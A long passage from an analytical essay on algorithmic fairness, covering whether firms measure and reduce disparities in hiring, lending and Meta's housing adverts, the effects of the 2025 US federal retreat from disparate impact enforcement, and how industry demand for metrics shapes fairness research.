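The US government can make such demands because it buys so much and can choose between several laboratories. A single employer has much less influence over a vendor, and an academic team that needs a bank's records may have almost none. Northeastern's auditors were in a stronger position than most researchers because their salaries came from elsewhere and pymetrics wanted the university's name on the audit. They used that position to win the right to publish, but not to question the metric.

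In hiring and lending, powerful partners seem to do more to make firms measure fairness more carefully than to change which metrics they use. Partners have good reason to check a number they may have to defend to a regulator, but less reason to ask for a metric that reveals a legal problem nobody has raised. Applicants and borrowers might want such a metric, but they are not parties to the contracts between firms and their partners. They can sometimes gain influence through publicity, as when advocacy groups persuaded the lender Upstart to accept an outside monitor.

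An employer has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, because replacing a hiring system later is expensive. Before signing, it could ask every vendor to report how many applicants from each group remain after each hiring stage, and to repeat the counts after each update. A vendor could do this without revealing how its software works, as long as the employer or the job platform told it which group each applicant belongs to.

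## Whether adopting metrics reduces disparities, and whether it lasts without pressure

An employer that gets its vendors to report group counts has more information, but its applicants are no better off until someone changes the software. There are therefore three separate questions: how many firms measure disparities, whether the measured disparities shrink, and whether firms end up treating people more equally. There is much more evidence on the first question than on the third.

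### How many firms measure

Outside closely supervised industries, the answer is probably not many. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. Two of the paper's tables count the same answers differently:

| How practitioners checked fairness | First table | Second table |
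|---|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics, such as equalised odds | 3 | 2 |
| No formal metric, or only ad hoc checks | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy or similar measures instead of a fairness metric | 11 | 16 |

The paper's text matches the first table. By either count, at least 23 of the 26 did not use a fairness metric.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness metric. One participant said a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The hypothetical interview software from the first section would pass that test, since it is correct for 84% of group A and 86% of group B, yet its impact ratio is 0.73.

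When fairness competed with performance or deadlines, 16 participants left it out of the decision. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Even a data science manager who used several fairness metrics said fairness would lose priority unless someone made it a product requirement.

These results look very different from those for US banks, where almost everyone interviewed believed that regulators expected tests. They also look worse than those in the recent review by Deng and colleagues, who found that firms used fairness toolkits routinely. Differences between the samples probably explain some of this, since many of the 26 participants were researchers or early in their careers. Boufaied and colleagues found no clear pattern by role, seniority or region, and concluded that the problem is industry-wide. But with only 26 people, they could have detected only very large differences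 between groups.

Firms can also know about a disparity without a metric and choose not to act on it. Between August 2023 and February 2024, another researcher interviewed 25 leaders, data scientists and investors at companies that use smartphone data to make loans in poorer countries. All but one of the companies insisted that they were fair, although they had no common definition of fairness. One chief executive already knew that women in his markets received fewer and smaller loans than men, so a fairness metric would have added little to his knowledge. He was frustrated with critics who, as he saw it, wanted lenders to distribute loans equally and to remedy economic injustice.

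### Meta's housing adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook, is the best-documented case of a company that had to reduce a disparity to a set target. An advertiser on Facebook can ask to reach everyone in a city, but Meta's software selects which of those people see the advert, partly by predicting who will click. An advert for a flat may therefore be shown mostly to people of one race or sex, even if the landlord never asked for that.

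The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that this broke the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the settlement included a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. This was a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

For each housing advert, the system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the people who saw this one. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of the eligible audience and $d_g$ is its share of the advert's impressions (the number of times Meta showed it), then

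$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Variance here means roughly the fraction of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience, not variance in the usual statistical sense. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is 0.10. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race, and estimates race with BISG, as US lenders do.

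Meta weights each person in the eligible audience by how many adverts they saw in the previous 30 days. An audience of two women who each saw 300 adverts and two men who each saw 200 would count as 60% female. The target therefore reflects any existing difference in how much each group uses the platform.

Meta corrects the delivery through its advertising auctions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formula:

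$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The advert with the highest total value appears. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 1, a 3% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01, for a total of 0.04 (1 × 0.03 + 0.01). It loses to a rival worth 0.045. If the advert has reached too few women and the viewer resembles those it has missed, the system might raise the bid by 20%, which lifts the total to 0.046, and the housing advert wins. The software that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, and never receives the viewer's own race or sex.

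### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on targets that required Meta to bring a set percentage of adverts, rather than every advert, under a limit. Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, checked the results every four months. The table compares Guidehouse's first report, from June 2023, with its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

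| Share of housing adverts within the limit | First target | First result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, and did better in the later one even though the targets had risen. Guidehouse verified Meta's compliance in the periods between them. None of the disparity tests described so far for New York or Singapore had a required result that grew stricter over time.

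Guidehouse's recalculated percentages matched Meta's exactly, but it had to work from totals that Meta supplied. It tested the method itself on a synthetic set of users and adverts and found, for instance, that the results were sensitive to the minimum BISG probability Meta required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's cut-off of 50% reasonable, and concluded that none of its observations changed the verdict.

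Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid for its work, with the government's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse did not run test adverts and received no information about costs. It could confirm the arithmetic but had only a limited ability to check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly.

### What the targets leave out

The formula counts impressions rather than people, so even an accurate report could hide a large disparity in who sees an advert. If Meta showed a job advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would receive half the impressions. If the eligible audience were also split evenly between men and women, the variance would be zero.

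The targets also count every advert equally, whatever its size. With a target of 81%, Meta could leave the largest 19% of adverts uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using about 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Nobody has shown that Meta exploited this, but Guidehouse's percentages were not enough to rule it out. Separate targets for large and small adverts would fix this problem.

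A third weakness is that Meta could meet the targets by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone else. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) calls this "leveling down", as do Imana and colleagues. (Upturn is a US nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights.)

Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by buying 36 pairs of adverts, spending $20 on each advert over 24 hours. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because Meta would have rejected a housing advert without the label. They were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, and were aimed at North Carolina voters, whose race appears in public records.

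The system changed who saw the adverts. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10% without the system, but fell below 10% in all 18 with it and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs that tested it.

These figures probably make Meta's system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those audiences will tend to be close to their own average. Golf and hair adverts still reached much more similar audiences with the system than without it, but this does not show that those audiences matched the eligible one.

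However, with the system on, the average advert reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. Both groups saw the hair advert less in four of six comparisons. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach a smaller but more balanced audience. Some people the settlement was meant to help may never see an advert they would otherwise have seen.

Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advert's budget between groups in advance. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to the advertiser. But the settlement did not require Meta to maintain the number of people reached, and Guidehouse did not have to measure it.

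### The same system without a legal target

The settlement covered only housing adverts. Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts as well, so researchers can compare a required correction with a voluntary one on the same platform.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair advert again, this time labelled as a job or credit advert.

| Label on the advert | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
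|---|---|
| Housing (targets required by the settlement) | 43–44% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| None (system off) | 60–65% |

The estimated target was 42%. The housing label brought the advert close to that target, while the other two labels left the advert at least 13 percentage points away, outside the 10% limit. Meta has not published targets for job and credit adverts, so it may allow a larger gap for them.

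The test used only one advert and three audiences, and real job adverts could behave differently. It is still some of the most direct evidence available on whether a firm measures and corrects disparities as carefully when nobody requires it to. Meta had already built the software and was running it on those adverts, so a lack of technology does not explain the difference. When the settlement was announced, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

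According to the Justice Department, the court's oversight of Meta's housing adverts was to run through 27 June 2026. Once it ends, the Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination, but Meta no longer has to meet agreed percentages or satisfy a reviewer. If Meta treats housing adverts as it treated job adverts in 2025, most of the correction could disappear without Meta announcing that it had switched the system off.

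### The Upstart impasse

Upstart, the online lender that accepted an outside monitor in December 2020, had stronger reasons to cooperate than many firms. It had signed an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, and its reputation depended on the claim that AI could make lending more inclusive.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found less discriminatory models that would have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, but the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a replacement could lose.

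The monitor's proposal to allow for uncertainty shows why agreement was hard. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.700, but its AUC ranges from 0.692 to 0.708 across different samples of borrowers. An alternative model with an AUC of 0.695 is within that range, so the lender cannot be confident that it will perform worse on next year's applicants. Under the monitor's approach, the lender should treat the two models as comparable and prefer the fairer one.

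A lender could reasonably object that small losses add up. If every new model may be 0.005 worse than the last, five updates could lower the AUC from 0.700 to 0.675. A less accurate model also costs the lender money, which it may recover by approving fewer people or charging more. To keep the losses from accumulating, the lender could compare each new model with the most accurate one available at the time instead of with its predecessor. The lender and the monitor would still have to agree on the width of the range.

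The main difference between Meta and Upstart was what happened after the measurement. Meta had to meet a numerical target backed by a court. At Upstart, the metric worked as intended. The monitor found a disparity, listed alternatives and made a recommendation, but could not make the lender adopt a fairer model.

### Equal rates and unequal treatment

Technical fixes can reduce a measured disparity. Narla tested one from Fairlearn, which sets a separate cut-off score for each group, on data about subjects such as criminal justice, lending and health. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2. It also narrowed the gap in the other five after Narla either left out very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not been trained on. But in three of the four cases where the gap began below 0.05, the fix widened it. A firm that applies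 such a tool to every model as a precaution could do some harm.

In each case, though, the tool and the test used the same kind of data. Narla also cites hiring research by Sariola and colleagues, who found in 2026 that resampling hiring data could make a model appear to reach parity on the usual measures while audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

Resampling adds or removes records until each group has the same share of successful applicants, which removes the difference in success rates from the model's training data. In an audit study, researchers send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually the name. If one group's applications get more replies, qualifications cannot explain the difference.

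A simple example shows how the two can disagree.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with strong CVs | 50% | 75% |
| Selected, among strong CVs | 80% | 70% |
| Selected, among weaker CVs | 40% | 30% |
| Selected overall | 60% | 60% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but anyone in group B is 10 percentage points less likely to be selected than someone in group A with an equally good CV. The overall rates match only because group B's applicants are stronger. Resampling can produce this pattern if past employers demanded more from group B, because resampling changes how many successful group B applicants are in the training data, but not how good they had to be to succeed.

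The four-fifths rule would miss this, and so would every audit published under New York's hiring law, because they compare selection rates. Equal opportunity would catch it if "qualified" meant having a strong CV, but could miss it if "qualified" meant that a past employer had hired the person. Audit studies have weaknesses too, since names can suggest social class as well as race, and invented applicants can only test the stage when someone reads the application. But they come much closer than these metrics to measuring how an employer treats people, and almost nobody uses them to check whether a fairness fix has worked.

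### The federal withdrawal as a test

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability as far as the law allows, and to review their open cases. The order created something like an experiment on why firms measure fairness.

The agencies moved quickly. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact and removed references to it from their handbook. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, made a similar change in August. In September the EEOC decided to close its remaining complaints based only on disparate impact, leaving workers to sue for themselves. It later planned to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

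The CFPB's 2026 rule went further than changing instructions to staff by removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that this does not settle whether the Act itself forbids disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. The law is even clearer for mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

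What firms do next should depend on why they adopted fairness metrics. If they measure because metrics help them manage their models, most are likely to keep measuring. If they measure because they fear inspection, as many people in lending said, testing is likely to decline once examiners stop asking about it. If the tests were mainly for display, firms are likely to drop them or replace them with something else they can show, such as the tests of political neutrality that federal buyers now ask about.

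If banks keep testing for lending disparities after examiners stop asking, that is imperfect evidence that the practice lasts without pressure. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that stops testing in 2026 could face claims under a different administration in 2031. A cautious lawyer would advise it to continue even if no examiner asked. Banks also have staff, software and written policies for fair lending that take time to dismantle, so a year or two of continued testing would not prove that it would last for ten.

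Firms might also keep some parts of the process and abandon others. Calculating an impact ratio takes little work. Searching thousands of models for a fairer one takes more, and adopting that model may reduce accuracy. The search may also look riskier since the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against disparate impact liability. Firms are therefore most likely to drop the search first and keep calculating disparities each quarter. Surveying firms only on whether they "test for fairness" would miss this change.

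### What the states can replace

Several states have tried to fill the gap, mostly by creating or confirming legal liability.

New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover lending, housing and employment, and apply to automated tools as well as human decisions. Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact, and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to set up a system for testing its models.

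California took a more unusual approach in employment regulations that came into force in October 2025. A court may consider whether an employer tested its hiring software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations do not require testing, but employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The court's role partly answers the lawyer who warned that testing without a mandate can add to a firm's legal risk, because having no test results can now count against an employer too.

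In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's for criticism. A company deciding that winter whether to hire people for bias testing could not safely assume the law would take effect as written.

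State law may keep lenders at legal risk, but it is a poor replacement for inspection. State officials can sue a national bank for breaking state law, but they generally cannot send examiners into it as federal regulators can. They have more power over lenders they license themselves, such as many online lenders. If banks measure disparities because they are supervised, the states have replaced the less important part of the old system, at least for the largest banks. Testing should largely continue in states such as New Jersey if liability is enough to motivate it.

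### Whether firms have stopped testing

There is little direct evidence yet on whether firms keep testing for fairness once the pressure is gone. Black and colleagues describe their interviews as a record of practice just before the government began to dismantle the rules. The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues include too few people from supervised firms to show a change. Banks do not publish their tests, and a firm that stops testing has no reason to disclose it.

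The most obvious first step would be to repeat the lending interviews with more precise questions. Interviewers could ask how many models the bank tested this year and last, how many searches for alternatives it began, how many alternatives it adopted, and whether the fair lending staff have kept their jobs and their power to block a model. Vendors of testing software could answer some of these questions from their sales records.

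Mortgage data would help researchers measure outcomes, because lenders still have to disclose individual applications, including the applicant's race and the decision. Researchers can compare approval ratios before and after the federal change, but a fall could also reflect changes in interest rates or the mix of applicants. A better design would compare state-licensed lenders in states that enforce disparate impact rules with similar lenders elsewhere. If the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.84 in the first group and from 0.85 to 0.80 in the second, the four-point difference would suggest that state pressure had an effect. However, the public data omit credit scores, and mortgages are only one kind of loan.

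Disparities can also grow without anyone deciding to allow it. When a lender retrains a model or starts serving a different region, the gap between groups may widen even if the model's overall accuracy holds steady. Narla simulated such drift and found that a running total of small excesses could detect it, but he did not observe it in a live product. A firm that has stopped measuring would not get this warning, and neither would researchers who rely on the firm to report problems.

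Meta would be the easiest company to check. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, published their data, and spent at most $1,440 running their 36 pairs of adverts. Now that the agreed period of oversight has passed, another team could repeat the housing test and compare the results with those from 2025.

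## What the demand for metrics does to research

Outside researchers can test how Meta delivers housing adverts by buying some. But studying a bank's lending model or an employer's screening software usually requires the company's permission, and the company may want something in return. Some critics believe that these corporate partners, together with regulators, narrow research to questions that a team can answer with measurements and turn into deliverables before its funding ends. Others believe that fairness research had drifted away from the problems firms face, and that outside demands help correct this.

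The critics worry most about socially oriented research, which draws on computation, social science and the people a system affects. A study of how rejected applicants appeal, for example, needs months of interviews and access to the people involved.

### Abstraction traps and the category error

Selbst, boyd and colleagues gave the critics much of their vocabulary in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argued that abstraction and modular design, two basic habits of computer science, can make attempts to build fair systems ineffective or even dangerous. Abstraction means leaving out details that do not matter for the task, and in fairness research these details are often social. Modular design means building parts that work anywhere.

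Selbst and colleagues named five traps, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises. Most of them could catch the hypothetical employer from the first section:

- The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that ought to be fair. A team might test the software's recommendations but ignore the recruiters who decide whom to call.
- The portability trap is reusing a solution in a social setting it was not designed for. The 80% threshold from US hiring guidelines, for instance, turned up in a credit-scoring example in Singapore.
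- The formalism trap is expecting a formula to capture everything that fairness means. An applicant may think it unfair that nobody will explain her rejection, whatever the impact ratio.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how technology changes the organisation that adopts it. Recruiters who receive a ranked list may stop reading the other applications.
- The solutionism trap is forgetting that the best solution may not involve technology. The employer might do more good by advertising its jobs more widely.

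A team can fall into any of these traps without a project partner, but a partner can push it into one. A bank that supplies a table of past loans has already settled much of how the problem is framed. Packaging ethics work as a toolkit may have a similar effect. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) argues that the portability that helps an ethics toolkit spread also strips out context, and that attention and money may then go to whatever fits into a toolkit. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds the framing trap in work on how much accuracy is lost when a model is made fairer, the question that lenders and their monitors argue about. It adds that presenting fairness as a problem mathematics can solve gives this research a special legitimacy that is not given to fields that have studied fairness without "solving" it.

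One reply is that abstraction is unavoidable. It happens whenever separate disciplines exchange information (de Troya, 2025). A lawyer who summarises a case for an engineer, for example, also leaves things out. Selbst and colleagues accept that abstraction is useful and ask researchers to accept the tension it creates. The traps they describe are more useful as a checklist than as an argument against metrics.

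Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the experience as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he distinguishes two things people might mean when they ask whether an algorithm is fair. They might be asking about the software's statistics, which have only a loose connection to what happens to people, or about the whole process that produces a decision, which nobody can judge from the software alone. The category error is to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. He wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation, its staff and its rules along with its software.

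When Kentucky's courts adopted a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within each county, both groups benefited about equally.

In a hypothetical example, a rural county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, an urban county has 200 white and 800 Black defendants, and judges in both release half of each group. After judges start receiving the score, rural judges release 70% of each group and urban judges release 52%. Across the two counties, the release rate rises to 66.4% for white defendants but only 55.6% for Black defendants. This gap of nearly 11 points would appear whichever fairness metric the score satisfied.

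Some disputes are about politics rather than measurement. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. A metric can express that gap, but Narayanan thinks that how far Amazon should make up for the country's history is a question for democratic politics, and that choosing a clever definition of fairness will not settle it.

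"Category error" is probably too strong. Narayanan himself thinks people can use metrics to detect a discriminatory system, and he credits the fairness movement with some real corrections, including to Meta's system for housing adverts. If a metric can reveal a real problem, then measuring the software is incomplete but not a category error. His argument is more convincing as a complaint about which problems researchers study. Even if COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants, had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime that has not happened, and far fewer fairness papers discuss that objection.

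### Where the data and the money come from

The claim that partners narrow research has four steps: partners supply the money and data, they want metrics, researchers therefore find it easiest to publish on problems that a metric defines, and researchers drop other questions. Fahimi and colleagues suggested much of this after their ten interviews, and surveys of published papers now allow a rough test of each step.

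Research on software fairness often relies on the same three public datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies, most of them selected from 1,722 search results up to September 2025. Of the 95 studies, 48 used Adult (US census records), 37 used German Credit (which describes only 1,000 people) and 30 used the COMPAS records.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 meetings of the field's main conference, on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and found that the same three datasets were used most often. Only 23 of the papers used original real-world data. A few teams may have worked on a partner's confidential records and then published results on public data that others could check, but the typical fairness paper does not seem to depend on a bank for its data.

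Funding is harder to trace, because we cannot tell from an author's affiliation who paid for the work. In the mapping by Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 82 of the 95 studies had only academic authors, 13 had authors from both universities and companies, and none came from companies alone. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined funding more directly. It counted computer science faculty who had ever received funding from large technology companies or worked for them, with a separate count for those who had published on AI ethics. This measure is very broad, since it treats a small award from years ago the same as a full salary, and it does not show who chose the research question. It also covers large technology companies, which differ from the banks and insurers that Fahimi and colleagues heard about, whose projects often had public funding.

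Some researchers worry about companies' influence. Laufer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with the conference, but only 60 replied. Some of them criticised the conference's ties to industry, and one feared that companies would adopt technical methods as "empty and detrimental solutionism". People with a complaint were probably more likely to reply.

Research with company ties is not always narrow either. danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research when she co-wrote the paper on abstraction traps, and two researchers from Fujitsu helped run the study of lay people described below.

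### Whether partners' metrics decide what researchers publish

The lenders' testing programmes and the questionnaires for hiring vendors show that partners want metrics, but US lenders, at least, do not want the ones researchers use most. In the mapping, 26 studies used gaps in error rates, 25 used the gap in selection rates and 24 used equal opportunity. Only 13 used the disparate impact ratio, which lenders rely on along with the standardised mean difference. Lenders seldom look at error rates. If they set the research agenda, the order would probably be different.

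This evidence is limited because the ratio and the gap both come from the same selection rates, so the choice between them may mean little. Other partners may also prefer other metrics, since Singapore's credit-scoring example used equal opportunity. Still, much of the influence seems to run from researchers to firms through the toolkits.

There is better evidence that metrics shape what people publish. Of the 95 studies, 56 dealt with fairness between groups, 36 with fairness between individuals and only two with causes and dependencies. Detecting bias was a goal of 75 studies, reducing it of 56 and explaining it of only 21. Six studies addressed how a team defines the problem. A metric is very useful for detecting a gap and checking whether a fix has narrowed it, but much less useful for finding out why the gap exists.

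The conference papers have a similar emphasis. Laufer and colleagues classified 69% of them as fairness papers, and most of those concerned gaps in outcomes between social groups. Procedural fairness, which concerns how an organisation reaches its decisions, received little attention. The papers on accountability mostly proposed audit tools or industry standards, and said little about regulation or how to enforce it. Companies would presumably welcome this, since most would rather audit themselves than be inspected. But engineers who knew little about law might have written the same papers without encouragement from companies.

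### Whether other questions disappear

Socially oriented research at the conference grew while companies were building metrics into their products. Laufer and colleagues found that papers on law, social science and ethics became more common between 2018 and 2021, and that attention to accountability increased every year. About a third of papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, compared with 19% that used quantitative empirical methods such as randomised experiments.

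Nepomuceno and Petrillo could hardly have found such work, because they searched the computer science literature for papers that mention both "software" and "fairness". An ethnography of a welfare office in a sociology journal would not appear in their results. Their mapping is therefore evidence mainly of what computer scientists study.

The two kinds of research may be separating. Fahimi and colleagues describe new meetings for purely computational work on social problems, while the big machine learning conferences have become more open to technical fairness papers. Separation also has a drawback. Narayanan complains that scholars who took a more structural approach engaged less with how the systems work and were left mostly with blunt questions, such as whether anyone should build a system at all.

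The clearest example of a missing question is whether hiring software works. Vendors like to publicise bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. The pymetrics audit, which left out job relevance, fits this pattern. Bavarian journalists instead tested a video interview tool from outside. When they digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video, or glasses to the candidate's face, the tool gave much higher scores. The question was therefore not especially hard to study, but researchers who needed a vendor's cooperation were unlikely to ask it.

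Narayanan's own programme would probably make researchers more dependent on partners, because studying a whole bureaucracy requires observing its staff, reading its case files and following its appeals, and a bank can refuse all of that. Courts and welfare agencies may be easier to study than companies because they keep public records, but they often deal with different problems.

### What affected people choose

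If experts' metrics left out something important, people outside the field might choose different ones. *I think this is fair* reports the most direct test of this. The researchers showed participants a credit-scoring model and asked them which characteristics to check for unfairness and how. The analysis covers 26 participants, who together made 128 pairings of a characteristic with a metric. The table compares their choices with the metrics in the 95 software studies.

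| Metric | Times participants chose it (of 128) | Software studies that used it (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 2 |
| A metric of their own | 28 | not applicable |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 24 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | not listed |
| Consistency | 18 | not listed |
| Equalised odds or a related gap | 10 | 26 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 25 |

Conditional statistical parity compares the selection rates of people who match on a legitimate factor, such as loan size. Consistency requires similar people to get similar results. When participants designed their own metric, they usually combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness.

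Participants also checked more characteristics than experts usually do. They selected six on average, while experts who use this dataset often look at age, sex and whether someone is a foreign worker. Of the 26 participants, 15 wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for having a telephone registered in their name. One participant called the telephone question "just nonsense".

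The difference between experts and lay people is smaller than the table suggests. In this study, counterfactual fairness meant that changing one characteristic, and nothing else, should leave the decision the same. With $f$ for the model, $a$ for the characteristic, $a'$ for its changed value and $x$ for everything else about the person,

$$f(x, a) = f(x, a')$$

Software researchers often test something very similar under another name. Themis and Adversarial Discrimination Finder, two of the tools that the 95 studies mention most often, search for pairs of people who differ only in a protected characteristic but get different results.

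This definition also has a serious weakness, because a model that never uses $a$ satisfies it automatically. A US bank whose model leaves out race would pass the test for race, even with an impact ratio of 0.75. The test is more informative for inputs the model does use, such as the telephone, the input for which participants chose it most often. There is also a causal version, in which changing someone's race or sex also changes whatever it has influenced, such as income. This version is much more demanding, but somebody has to decide what influences what. A regulator that adopted the participants' favourite metric could therefore end up with a weaker test than the one lenders already use.

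The study's design also left out some views. The researchers recruited 30 people but excluded four for caring more about which information a bank should use than about the results for different groups. They also dropped some answers from three others, who wanted the model to ignore certain characteristics. These are common ideas about fairness, but they did not fit a study of outcome metrics. Most participants were young, and all worked with the German Credit dataset, which doesn't record race.

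A follow-up study gave people more freedom. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words and then helped them turn the description into a test. Participants could set rules for the process as well as the outcome, for example that sex must not affect the score, or that being a foreign worker must count for less than credit history. One participant wanted to measure

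$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=\text{good} \mid Y=\text{good},\ \text{foreign worker},\ \text{late payments in the past})$$

This metric is the share of creditworthy foreign workers with past late payments whom the model rates as good risks. It applies equal opportunity to a very specific group, and a bank might have too few such customers to measure it reliably. Each session took about an hour and a half, and the researchers sometimes wrote code during the session to calculate what a participant had asked for. Luo and colleagues show that lay people can produce usable criteria with enough help.

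### What lenders need and researchers have neglected

Lending offers the best support for the view that partners' demands would improve research. Black and colleagues found an especially wide gap between academic methods and lending practice. Researchers usually assume that they know everyone's group, that there are two or four groups, and that the people building the model can see the results of the fairness tests. Lenders often have to work with estimates of race and consider many groups, and they often keep the test results from the people building the model.

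One engineer described working over a "2 by 7 matrix", presumably two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. Suppose a bank compares 13 of these 14 groups with the remaining one and tests each difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model treated every group equally and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{13}$, or about 49%. The tests are not independent, because they share a comparison group, but the bank should still expect many more false alarms than with two groups.

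Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated each study they reviewed on the European Commission's nine-point scale of how close a technology is to use. They placed 50 studies at levels 3 to 5, which run from proof of concept to early validation, and only 11 at the top two levels. Seven studies dealt with deployment and nine with maintenance, even though disparities can grow long after a launch. Nepomuceno and Petrillo want universities and companies to work together more closely.

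Closer collaboration between researchers and lenders would probably produce better tools for working with estimated race and with many groups, but it would not necessarily widen the range of questions researchers ask. Lenders concentrated on race and sex because regulators accepted that, and a participant told Black and colleagues that data on disability was "much, much more difficult to collect". A researcher who let lenders set the agenda would probably neglect disability too.

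The gaps in lending research count against the claim that project partners set the research agenda. If they did, errors in estimated race should be among the most studied topics in the field, since almost every large lender has to deal with them. The gaps may exist partly because lenders don't want public research on their weak points. A bank that paid for a study of how badly its race estimates hide disparities would be helping anyone who later sued it for discrimination.

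This evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. Partners seem to have limited power to choose what the field studies, but considerable power to keep researchers from answering certain questions, such as those about lenders' race estimates and the validity of hiring software.

### Other explanations for the narrowing

Researchers' reliance on convenient public datasets would explain all three of the lending gaps. A public dataset either lists a person's race or omits it, so researchers who use one never have to estimate it. Most researchers reduce the groups to two. Anyone can open the whole file, so nobody has to design a test for a builder who is not allowed to see the results. If convenience is the main cause, a realistic public dataset with surnames, neighbourhoods and many groups would change what people study, even without requests from project partners.

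Black and colleagues note that theorists have worked a great deal on fairness across many groups, but that practitioners still lack usable tools. Publication incentives seem to explain this gap better than data does. Project partners would surely have asked for the tools first if they had been in charge. But researchers can publish a new theorem or algorithm as a paper, while a reliable program for a compliance officer takes years of maintenance and may earn its developers little credit. The work from more than half of the 95 studies is openly available, but releasing code once is much easier than supporting a bank that depends on it.

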